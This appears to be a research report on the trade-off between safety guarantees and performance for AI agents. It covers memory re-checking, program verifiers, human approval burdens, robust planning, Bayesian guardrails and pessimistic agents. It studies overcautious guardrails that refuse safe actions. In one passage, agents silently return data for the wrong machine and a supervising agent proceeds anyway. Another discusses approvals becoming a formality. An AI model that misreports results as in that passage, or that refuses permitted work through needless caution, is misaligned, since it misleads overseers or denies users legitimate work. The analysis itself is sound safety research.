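Agents also act on remembered facts, which may be out of date. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should re-check a fact before acting. "Verification" here means looking up a fact, such as a delivery address, again and doesn't involve a proof.

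Suppose a stored address is wrong with probability 10%. Refusing to ship costs £10, and a check costs £1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. If sending the parcel to the wrong place would cost L pounds, the expected costs are:

- ship at once: 0.1L
- check, and ship only if the check confirms the address: 1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.01L
- refuse: 10

The 0.18 is the chance that the check reports a problem, and the 0.01 is the chance that it confirms a wrong address. Shipping at once is cheapest when L is below about £31, and checking first is cheapest between £31 and £720. Above £720 the agent should refuse without checking, because even a confirmed address is too risky. Nine in ten of those refusals would be false rejections.

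Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-GUARD, estimates these quantities for each action and pays for a check only if the answer could change its decision. They compared it with five alternatives in two simulated environments. The table shows three of the five:

| Environment and method | Harmful actions let through | Average checking cost | Tasks completed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, never check | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 100% |
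| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| ToolSandbox, static version | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 38.8% |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-GUARD | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 44.2% |
| AppWorld, never check | 19.0% | 0 | 35.5% | 100% |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| AppWorld, static version | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% | 59.5% |
| AppWorld, AMV-GUARD | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% | 57.4% |

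Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent carries out an action the system approved. It can be lower than task success because the right response is sometimes to do nothing.

In ToolSandbox, AMV-GUARD cost 38% less than checking everything and refused no safe actions. Agents completed slightly more tasks with it than with no checking, so the penalty was negative. In AppWorld, where only the core of the system was used, it cost 63% less than checking everything but refused about 29% of safe actions. It retained 79% of the value achieved with no checking.

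The assurance is statistical. No harmful action got through in 600 distinct ToolSandbox cases, each run three times, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% in similar cases. The rate in AppWorld was 7.9%, so the ToolSandbox result may not hold elsewhere. That result also excludes harm caused by mistakes in the agent's own planning. With those included, 7% of ToolSandbox runs caused harm.

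### Safe programs that every rulebook leaves out

As described at the start, every sound verifier fails to approve some safe program, and this limit applies to a gatekeeper that reads an agent's program before it runs. Pérez-Acle proves that a finite rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs if it approves only safe ones and backs each approval with evidence a machine can check. If it left out only finitely many, adding them would make the rulebook complete, which is impossible.

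Secrecy is harder to check than a simple prohibition. The gatekeeper can detect a forbidden action by watching one run for long enough, but to find a leak it has to compare two runs with different secrets. If one run has published less than the other, the gatekeeper can't be sure there is a leak, because that run may have stopped or may just be slow. On 483,641 very short programs, Pérez-Acle's sound methods settled 98.2% of cases for a forbidden action but only 42.6% for secrecy. These percentages exclude programs whose true status was unknown.

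A crude rule can cause many false rejections. Pérez-Acle tested one that approves a small machine only if it contains no forbidden operation, even in parts that never run. The rule rejected 28% of the safe machines with three states and 53% of those with five.

The theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that approves every program its user needs. For example, a bank might need its agent to run any program that adds up recent payments and reports the total. If a machine can recognise programs of that form, and all of them are safe, the gatekeeper can approve every one. The bank may not need any of the safe programs that the gatekeeper rejects.

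CaMeL and PocketFlow avoid the problem by blocking a forbidden call when the agent attempts it, instead of checking the whole program in advance. An agent may then have to stop halfway through a task.

### Who writes the policies and approves the exceptions

In LLMbda, tool developers decide which sources are trusted and which actions need protection. The planning model writes the endorsements before reading any outside data, so it sets part of the policy itself. In AMV-GUARD, someone has to set a penalty for each kind of mistake if the environment doesn't supply one.

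Commercial agents leave much of this to the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products such as Claude Code and Copilot CLI, where users list the tools an agent may call and approve other actions as they arise. Many offer an "always allow" button. Each click reduces later interruptions by widening what the agent may do, either permanently or until the session ends.

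*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring the burden by counting the actions in each task that the policy can't clear, and reporting how many tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. In the CaMeL results with GPT-5.2, turning on the policies reduced success on banking tasks by 29 percentage points. Most of those tasks would presumably have succeeded if a person had approved every blocked payment, so as a rough estimate, 29 requests in 100 needed at least one approval. An office that sends its agent 1,000 such requests a day would have to make about 290 decisions, which is nearly five hours of work at a minute each.

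Reviewers who make that many decisions may stop reading the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals become a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that can't take effect. Careful reviewers can still miss a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

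### Permitted actions that still cause harm

A guarantee can cover access, such as "the agent reads only files in this folder", or data flow, such as "no private data reaches an outsider". An agent can satisfy both of these guarantees and still send a customer false advice or cancel the wrong order. Moon and Varshney exclude honesty and manipulation from the scope of their method because checking them requires interpreting what the AI's output means.

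Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the maintenance tasks. An agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the agent above it continued anyway. No policy would have blocked this, since the data came from an approved tool and went to an approved recipient. In a real plant, such an error could lead someone to declare a faulty pump fit for use.

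Ruling out harm of this kind requires a world model as well as a list of permitted actions. Moon and Varshney's method allows a policy to refer to the system's state, so engineers could add the battery's charge and its charging equation. The software could then block any order that might take the charge above 90 MWh. That guarantee would hold only if the battery's actual efficiency stayed within the range used in the equation. Nobody has a comparable equation for what happens after an agent sends an email.

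## The price of staying safe across a set of world models

The battery's safeguard had to allow for every charging efficiency between 0.90 and 0.99. Each value gives a different world model, and these models form an *uncertainty set*. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI, a guarantee can hold relative to a set of world models, which should err on the side of overstating the AI's possible effects where feasible. A larger set is more likely to include the true model, but it also rules out more actions.

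### A fast route and a slow route

A *robust* policy is the one whose worst return across the uncertainty set is highest. If J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m, and U is the uncertainty set, then

robust policy = the π that maximises [the minimum of J(π, m) over all m in U]

The *nominal* policy has the highest return in the single model that fits the data best. The price of robustness is the share of return that the robust policy loses if this best estimate is right:

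price = 1 − J(robust policy, best estimate) ÷ J(nominal policy, best estimate)

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that earns a reward of 10 per trip, but a failure subtracts 100. If the chance of failure is p, the expected return is 10 − 100p. A slow route always earns 7. The best estimate of p is 2%, but p may be as high as 5%.

| Route | Return if p is 2% | Return if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
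| Fast | 8 | 5 |
| Slow | 7 | 7 |

The nominal policy takes the fast route and the robust policy takes the slow one. The robust policy earns 7 instead of an expected 8, a loss of 12.5%.

Better data can remove this loss. If the owner can show that p is below 3%, the fast route yields more than 7 even in the worst case. Three failures in 150 trips give an upper limit on p of about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to just under 3% takes about 900 trips at the same failure rate. But a robot that always takes the slow route never makes those trips, so the loss continues. Someone has to test the fast route without the guarantee, find records from other robots, or pay for a better model.

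The owner can also use worst-case reasoning only for safety and the best estimate for earnings. If the safety specification allows a failure chance of up to 5%, the robot can take the fast route and lose no earnings. If the limit is 4%, it has to take the slow one.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses a similar rule to train controllers whose sensor readings may be wrong. The method maximises the ordinary return subject to a minimum worst-case return. Training usually balances the two with a fixed weight, which researchers find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead raise the weight when the controller misses the minimum and lower the weight otherwise. They estimate the worst case with approximate formulas, so the training doesn't by itself prove that the controller meets the minimum.

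### A game against nature

The robot makes a single choice, but most controllers have to plan a long series of them. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) show how to do this robustly. In a *Markov decision process*, each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. In the robust version, the exact probabilities are unknown but lie within a known set. The controller plays against an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the worst probabilities from the set.

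If nature can choose separately for every state and action, a program can solve the game by working backwards from the last step:

V(s) = maximum over actions a of [minimum over p in P(s, a) of (reward + expected V of the next state)]

Here V(s) is the best return the controller can guarantee from state s, and P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state after action a. The program computes the values of later states before it reaches s, so it only has to solve one small minimisation for each action. Without the minimisation, this is the standard method for planning with known probabilities.

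The extra computation is modest for small problems. In the technical report behind the 2005 paper, Iyengar (2002) found that robust planning took about twice as long as ordinary planning with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, though he hadn't optimised the code. This planning is done before the controller starts work.

### Why separate worst cases are overcautious

Suppose a drone's battery holds 22 units of energy, and the wind blows all day from either the east or the west. Each leg of a return trip takes 12 units against the wind and 8 with it, so the trip always takes 20. But the planning program assumes the worst wind for each leg separately, which means a headwind both ways. It calculates that the trip needs 24 units and rejects a safe flight.

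Engineers can fix this by adding the wind direction to the state, so that both legs have to use the same wind. But each variable they add multiplies the number of states.

Iyengar gives an example with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. Suppose we know that between 20 and 40 of the balls are blue. The chance of red is exactly one third whatever the number. But separate worst cases can assume 20 blue balls when calculating the chance that the ball isn't green, and 40 when calculating the chance that it is then red:

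50/90 × 30/70 ≈ 24%

A ticket that pays £90 for a red ball is worth £30 on average. A robust player would value it at about £21 and trade it for a guaranteed £25.

Separate choices are reasonable when conditions change between decisions. Iyengar contrasts road traffic, where delays may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, with data networks, where messages travel so fast that conditions may still be the same.

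Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* compares a game in which nature must choose the transition probabilities once with one in which it can choose again at every step. They write that the first game seems hard to solve. The second is easy, and its worst-case cost is at least as high, so a plan that is acceptable in the second game is also acceptable in the first. They prove that the two games have the same value for tasks that go on indefinitely and give later costs less weight. This equivalence doesn't help the drone, because nature can still choose a different wind in each state.

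How conservative a policy must be also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose an action has ten possible outcomes, each with a probability of 10% give or take 5 points. If the set treats these ranges as independent, the worst case gives the five worst outcomes 15% each and the five best 5% each. Data that make one such error plausible usually make ten at once very unlikely. Nilim and El Ghaoui therefore warn that interval sets can lead to very conservative policies. They instead limit the total discrepancy from the best estimate, measured by *relative entropy*. By this measure, moving all ten probabilities to their limits is more than ten times as large a change as raising one to 15% and shrinking the others equally.

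*Robust Markov Decision Processes* also derives the set from data, as a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the type of uncertainty set also affects the number of samples needed to learn a robust policy, a number it calls the "price of robustness".

### Guarding against a limited number of errors

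Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, reduce overcaution by assuming that only some of the uncertain numbers will be at their worst. Their method applies to limits on a total, such as the weight of a cargo. The planner picks a number Γ and finds a solution that respects the limit even if any Γ of the n numbers reach their worst values together. If more than Γ of them go wrong, the limit will usually still hold, because other numbers will probably turn out better than expected. The chance of breaking it is at most

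exp(−Γ²/2n)

Suppose a transformer supplies 200 houses, and each draws 2 kW, give or take 1 kW. The expected total is 400 kW, and the highest possible total is 600 kW. For a violation chance of at most 1%, Γ has to be about 43:

Γ = √(2 × 200 × ln 100) ≈ 43

A 443 kW transformer is therefore enough. Planning for the worst case adds 50% to the capacity, whereas accepting a 1% risk adds 11%.

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on loading the most valuable cargo from 200 items, each of which might weigh up to 10% more or less than expected. Protection against every possible combination of weights reduced the cargo's value by 5.5%. With Γ at 36.8, the loss was only 1.5%, and the chance of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%. (That figure comes from a more precise bound. The simple formula gives 3.4%.)

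The probability bound assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. This assumption would fail on a very cold evening if every household turned up the heating and drew 3 kW. That would overload the transformer by 35%, and it might happen every winter. Errors in world models also often share a cause. A heatwave could reduce the efficiency of every battery on a site at once, and an incorrect equation would be wrong for all of them. The planner then has to model the shared cause or use a much larger Γ.

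### Grids that survive the loss of any one component

Electricity grid operators use robust planning every day. Under the *N−1* rule, they choose how much each power station generates so that the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one line, generator or transformer. This is called *security-constrained dispatch*. The uncertainty set contains the intact grid and one model for each component that might fail, so the rule resembles Bertsimas and Sim's method with Γ set to 1.

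Suppose a town needs 150 MW. Two lines, each with a capacity of 100 MW, can bring in power at £40 per MWh, and a local power station charges £80. Without the rule, the town would import all 150 MW. But if one line then failed, the other would be overloaded. To be secure, the town has to limit imports to 100 MW and buy the rest locally:

| Dispatch | Imported | Local | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
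| Ignoring failures | 150 MW | 0 | £6,000 |
| Secure against losing a line | 100 MW | 50 MW | £8,000 |
| Secure, with a battery on standby | 150 MW | 0 | £6,250 |

The rule raises the cost by a third. The last row assumes that the line can carry a brief overload and that a 50 MW battery will stand by for £5 per MW per hour. The battery takes over if a line fails, so the town can keep importing cheap power until then. A plan that includes the operator's response to a failure can be much cheaper than one that has to be safe without any response.

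The value of the insurance depends on how often lines fail. If each of the two lines fails once in five years, there is a failure every two and a half years on average. At £2,000 an hour, the town would pay about £44 million between failures, so the rule would save money only if it prevented a blackout that cost more than that. With the battery, the threshold falls to about £5.5 million.

The cost of securing a whole grid is hard to measure because no operator runs an unsecured grid for comparison, but there is some evidence about the cost of extra caution. Potomac Economics, which monitors the Texas electricity market, estimated that a new emergency reserve raised market costs by about $12 billion in 2023. Much of this was higher prices paid to generators rather than spending on extra fuel, so the loss to the economy as a whole was smaller.

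The rule can also fail when its uncertainty set is too small. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators disconnected almost at once. The operator was holding 1,000 MW of backup, enough to cover any one of these losses but not all of them together, and over a million customers lost power.

### Measured prices for controllers

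Iyengar compared robust and nominal policies in simulated problems where a player decides at each step whether to stop and take a reward or pay to continue. He estimated the probabilities from a simulated history and built uncertainty sets around them at various confidence levels. At 95%, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the nominal one if the estimates were right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. The two policies differed in only a few states, which suggests that a robust policy can usually make the same choices as a nominal one.

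Iyengar applied the uncertainty separately to each state. If each of 100 sets independently has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The policy may still earn more than its calculated worst case, since errors in different states partly cancel. But a proof that covers the whole model with 95% confidence would need about 99.95% confidence in each state, which requires larger sets and would probably raise the performance penalty above 15%.

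More recent experiments have found smaller performance losses for systems that follow linear equations and whose controllers minimize a cost that grows with the square of the error. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compared robust and nominal controllers on ten random problems for each size of uncertainty set. The robust controllers had much lower worst-case costs, and their costs under the best estimate were not substantially higher. These problems lasted only two steps, so errors had little time to build up.

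*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) gives figures for how much the robust controller loses when the best estimate is right and how much it gains in the worst case. The last column, calculated for this report from the paper's results, shows how likely the worst case must be for the robust controller to have a lower average cost, assuming that either the worst case or the best estimate holds.

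| Problem | Extra cost if the estimate is right | Saving in the worst case | Break-even chance of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, strong robustness | 0.008 | 0.080 | 9% |
| Two dimensions, mild robustness | less than 0.001 | 0.033 | under 2% |
| Five dimensions | 0.090 | 0.227 | 28% |

In the two-dimensional problems, robustness protects against the worst case with little loss of performance, but in five dimensions it is worthwhile only if the worst case is fairly likely. Each row averages ten random problems, and the robust settings differ, so these results don't show that the performance loss always rises with the number of dimensions.

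Ignoring uncertainty can substantially reduce worst-case reward, even in simple models. In *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), nominal controllers received rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1 per step in the worst cases of three small models, while robust controllers received 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for larger tasks such as controlling robots. It collected 17 methods for robust reinforcement learning and tested them under 273 kinds of disturbance, including sensor errors, delays and changes in how the robot moves. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do well. Methods that learned by interacting with their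 surroundings gained more from robustness than those that learned from fixed data.

Few of these methods would satisfy a verifier. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), robust Q-learning gives an exact worst-case guarantee, but it needs an explicit uncertainty set and a problem small enough to list every state in a table. A popular alternative for robots, which trains a second network to disturb the first, works without an explicit set but provides no formal guarantee. The penalties measured for methods with a guarantee therefore come mostly from small problems, and the results for large ones measure robustness that nobody has proved.

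### When the robust policy earns more

The price of robustness assumes that the best estimate is right. The delivery robot shows what happens if it isn't:

| True chance of failure | Fast route | Slow route | Gain from choosing the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 2% | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 3% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The robust policy earns more whenever the true chance of failure, p, is above 3%. Uncertainty about p isn't enough to make it the better choice on average, because the fast route's return falls linearly with p, so its expected return depends only on the average value of p. If p is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the average is 2% and the fast route still has an expected return of 8. The robust policy earns more on average only if the estimate of p is too optimistic.

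A policy's estimate for the option it chooses is often too optimistic. Suppose there are ten fast routes, each with a true failure chance of 4%, and the owner has tried each one 50 times. There is a 75% chance that at least one route has had no failures. The nominal policy picks such a route and earns an average of 6, although its estimate is 10. A robust policy would allow for a failure chance of almost 6%, which is compatible with 50 trips without a failure, so it would take the slow route and earn 7. The more options a system compares, the more likely it is to choose one that has merely been lucky, so a powerful optimiser with a rough world model has more to gain from robustness than a simple controller with a good one.

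Robustness also helps when returns fall at an increasing rate as conditions get worse. If a small error does little damage but a large one destroys the machine, the average return over all plausible models is lower than the return in the average model. The nominal policy doesn't account for this difference. An owner who couldn't survive a large loss may also reasonably prefer the robust policy even if it earns less on average.

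All of this depends on the set of models being roughly right. If the true failure chance on the slow route were 10%, because the owner had overlooked a flooded bridge, the robust policy would still choose that route for its worst-case guarantee of 7 and lose money. Widening the range for the fast route wouldn't help, because the error is in the slow route's failure chance, which the owner never thought to question.

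## Caution when the right theory of the world is unknown

A system can allow for dangers like the flooded bridge by keeping several *theories*, each a complete account of the world that gives a probability of harm for every action. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability. The system then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of theories that predicted new data well and lower that of the others. It can use these probabilities to decide which theories to ignore, whereas robust planning counts every model in its uncertainty set equally.

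### Three theories about a bridge

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a recently flooded bridge or take a detour.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of collapse if the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| The flood did no damage | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The flood weakened the deck | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The flood washed away the foundations | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The owner will tolerate a risk of up to 0.02. The robot could calculate the risk in three ways:

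- The average over all theories is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0108, so the robot crosses.
- The worst case over all theories is 0.9, so it takes the detour.
- The worst case without the least likely theory is 0.01, so it crosses.

Suppose a trip over the bridge earns 10, the detour earns 7, and a collapse costs 100. If the flood did no damage, crossing earns 9.9 on average, and refusing to cross loses 29% of that. If the probabilities are right, 99% of such refusals are false rejections. Refusing would still earn more on average than crossing if a collapse cost more than about 280.

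Taking the worst case over only the likelier theories can be less cautious than averaging over all of them. The foundations theory accounts for five-sixths of the average risk, so the worst case of the two likelier theories is slightly below the average. With a risk tolerance of 0.0105, the robot would take the detour if it used the average but cross if it used that worst case.

### How the cut-off sets both safety and penalty

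*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member sees, whereas the most alarmed member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct one. The committee can ignore the members whose theories are least plausible.

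Their rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the probabilities of all likelier theories)

The guardrail blocks an action if any remaining theory puts the probability of harm above the tolerance. In the bridge example, the foundations theory remains if α is at most 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped. As long as the true theory is kept, the guardrail never underestimates the risk, though it may overestimate it.

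Suppose the three bridge theories each started with a prior of one third, and evidence has since moved their probabilities to the present values. If the owner accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α can be 0.016, just under 0.05 ÷ 3. The guardrail then drops the foundations theory and the robot crosses. If the owner accepts only a 1% chance, α has to be below 0.0033, so the guardrail keeps the theory and the robot takes the detour, which reduces the trip's value by 29% if the bridge is sound.

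The cut-off also has to be lower when there are more theories. With a million equally likely theories at the start and a 5% chance of failure, the guardrail has to keep any theory with a probability above about 1 in 20 million. Considering more theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but it also means there are more alarming theories to rule out.

### Reward lost to overcaution

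Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has a list of features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a set limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers actions that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the dangerous ones.

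In 10,000 episodes per setting, guardrails with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. This happened even when the allowed risk was fairly high, because the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened, and the agent earned more but died often. When the most risk was allowed, it died early enough to reduce its reward too.

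For 95% confidence in this game, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. Larger values kept the risk estimate high enough more often than the theorem guarantees, but this is misleading because the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

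At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that used the average risk, and sometimes did worse on both reward and deaths. The extra computation needed to find the most alarming plausible theory therefore didn't reliably improve the results in this range.

The game exaggerates the penalty in one respect, because an episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every action. A robot that could take a detour instead would still earn some reward.

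Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They point out that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed an agent of this kind. Its mentor is a person or a policy known to be safe. At every step:

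1. The agent keeps its most probable theories until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across these theories.
3. It draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
4. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

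In the bridge example, a β of 0.95 keeps two theories and a β of 0.995 keeps all three.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad, but a computer must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory.

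The proof uses a doomsday theory, which matches the truth exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Both theories fit the data from before the event equally well, so that data cannot make the doomsday theory less likely relative to the truth. As long as the agent keeps this theory, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

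The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true theory and c is the doomsday theory's prior divided by w. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 0.999995. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w, but it doesn't change c.

This protection applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster would also wait for its mentor before trying a new drug or a new way of running a grid. Much of an advanced AI's value may come from novel ideas, so the loss could be large.

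The agent can still outperform its mentor using familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of ½. The agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will perform at the mentor's level. In the battery example at the start, human traders earned £0.80 million a year and the unchecked network earned £1.00 million. With the traders as mentors, the guarantee would allow the agent to earn 20% less than the network even in the long run, before counting the cost of the traders' time. The theorem also sets no limit on how often the agent defers to its mentor before the rate of deferral falls. If an hourly battery controller deferred on 5% of its decisions, the traders would have to make 438 decisions a year. That is manageable,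 but an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour would need a team of mentors at the same rate.

Nobody can run this agent in a complex environment, because calculating the probabilities of so many theories takes too much computation. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate, and the guarantees may not hold for an approximation.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

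*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a practical system called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without pursuing goals. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes it as still being built in November 2026.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if acting raises the odds too much. This should avoid some pointless refusals, since doing nothing can also be dangerous.

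The predictor is meant to estimate the average over theories, not the worst case, so its ideal estimate for the bridge would be 0.0108 and the robot would cross. A real predictor would only approximate this. If its estimate could be wrong by up to 0.01, the guardrail would have to reject any estimate above 0.01 to respect a tolerance of 0.02, and the robot would take the detour. A less accurate predictor therefore needs a wider margin and causes more false rejections.

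The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different risk, which is that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. The probability of this is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before any training
- the most that training can multiply this share

Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small but don't measure either one. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

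The design could also affect performance through its training data, which separates facts from claims, so "the bridge is safe" becomes "the council said the bridge is safe". Bengio and colleagues argue that this loses no information and that the predictor could match ordinary language models with the same data and computation, but they haven't tested this. Training can't reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, which rules out some forms of reinforcement learning. Averaging over several possible explanations can improve the predictor's answers but takes more computation.

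LawZero's research page features three papers, none of which measures the guardrail's effect on performance. One reports that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This result is about existing models and provides little evidence about the penalty of using Scientist AI.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

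The methods so far assign a probability to every theory. *Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty that nobody has good grounds to express as probabilities. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed with collaborators, combines probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the possibilities that have probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest.

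*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple infra-Bayesian agent on a game with two levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't set a probability that the world is risky, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has to. *Regret* is how much less an agent earns than it would if it knew the true world and followed the best policy for it.

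| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly safe setting, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 such pulls. The figures imply that a run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore earned about 30, 56% less than the Bayesian agent, which earned about 70.

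Caution is worthwhile here if the Bayesian agent's expectation might be badly wrong. Treating the medians as typical results, the infra-Bayesian agent does about 39 worse in a safe world and about 600 better in a risky one than a Bayesian agent that expects 1% of worlds to be risky. It does better on average if more than about 6% of worlds are actually risky. A Bayesian agent with accurate expectations would do at least as well on average without this extra caution.

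In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, each lever's chance of giving a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the lever with the higher minimum, even if the other one has had better odds for a long time. Its chance of a reward can therefore be up to 0.3 lower on every pull, indefinitely, than if it chose the other lever. This policy is right when an opponent is setting a trap, but it can sacrifice a lot of reward when there is no opponent.

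Infra-Bayesian agents can learn in some settings. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves upper bounds on a learning algorithm's regret in one such setting. But regret there is measured against the best return the agent could guarantee, so an agent with low regret may still earn less than an unconstrained one when conditions are favourable.

### When data makes caution fade

Caution fades as data accumulates under favourable conditions. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues proves that the probability of the true theory approaches 1 if the observations are independent samples from one unchanging process, the system's list of theories includes the true one, and every theory on the list makes different predictions. The probability of alarming false theories then approaches 0. The theorem doesn't include an estimate of how much data this takes.

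When observations depend on earlier ones, more data may never rule out a false theory. In one of the paper's examples, two theories differ only in what they predict for the first observation, so later observations can't change their probabilities. A more practical case is a system that learns about harm from sensors. As long as the sensors work, "harm happened" and "the sensors recorded harm" predict the same data, so the system can't tell which one it is supposed to avoid.

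The system may also never settle on one theory, however much data it gets, if the true theory isn't on its list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. As the tosses continue, the system will keep swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. No list is likely to contain a perfect theory of the real world, though a nearly correct theory may be good enough for many decisions.

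The theories that Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps eventually become accurate about the results of its own behaviour, but they can still disagree about actions that nobody takes. At the bridge, a single safe crossing would reduce the probability of the foundations theory from 1% to about 0.1%, because that theory gave a safe crossing only a 10% chance. Even the owner who wanted 99% confidence could then let the robot cross. But the guardrail blocks that first crossing, so someone else has to make it and accept a risk of about 1%.

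This risk is reasonable for a robot and a bridge, but not for an action that might permanently disable a national grid. Cohen and Hutter explain that irreversible mistakes make it impossible to limit regret in general environments. An agent that never tries an unfamiliar action may miss a large benefit forever, but trying it may do damage the agent can't recover from. If the agent can't safely observe anything that distinguishes the two cases, no policy does well in both.

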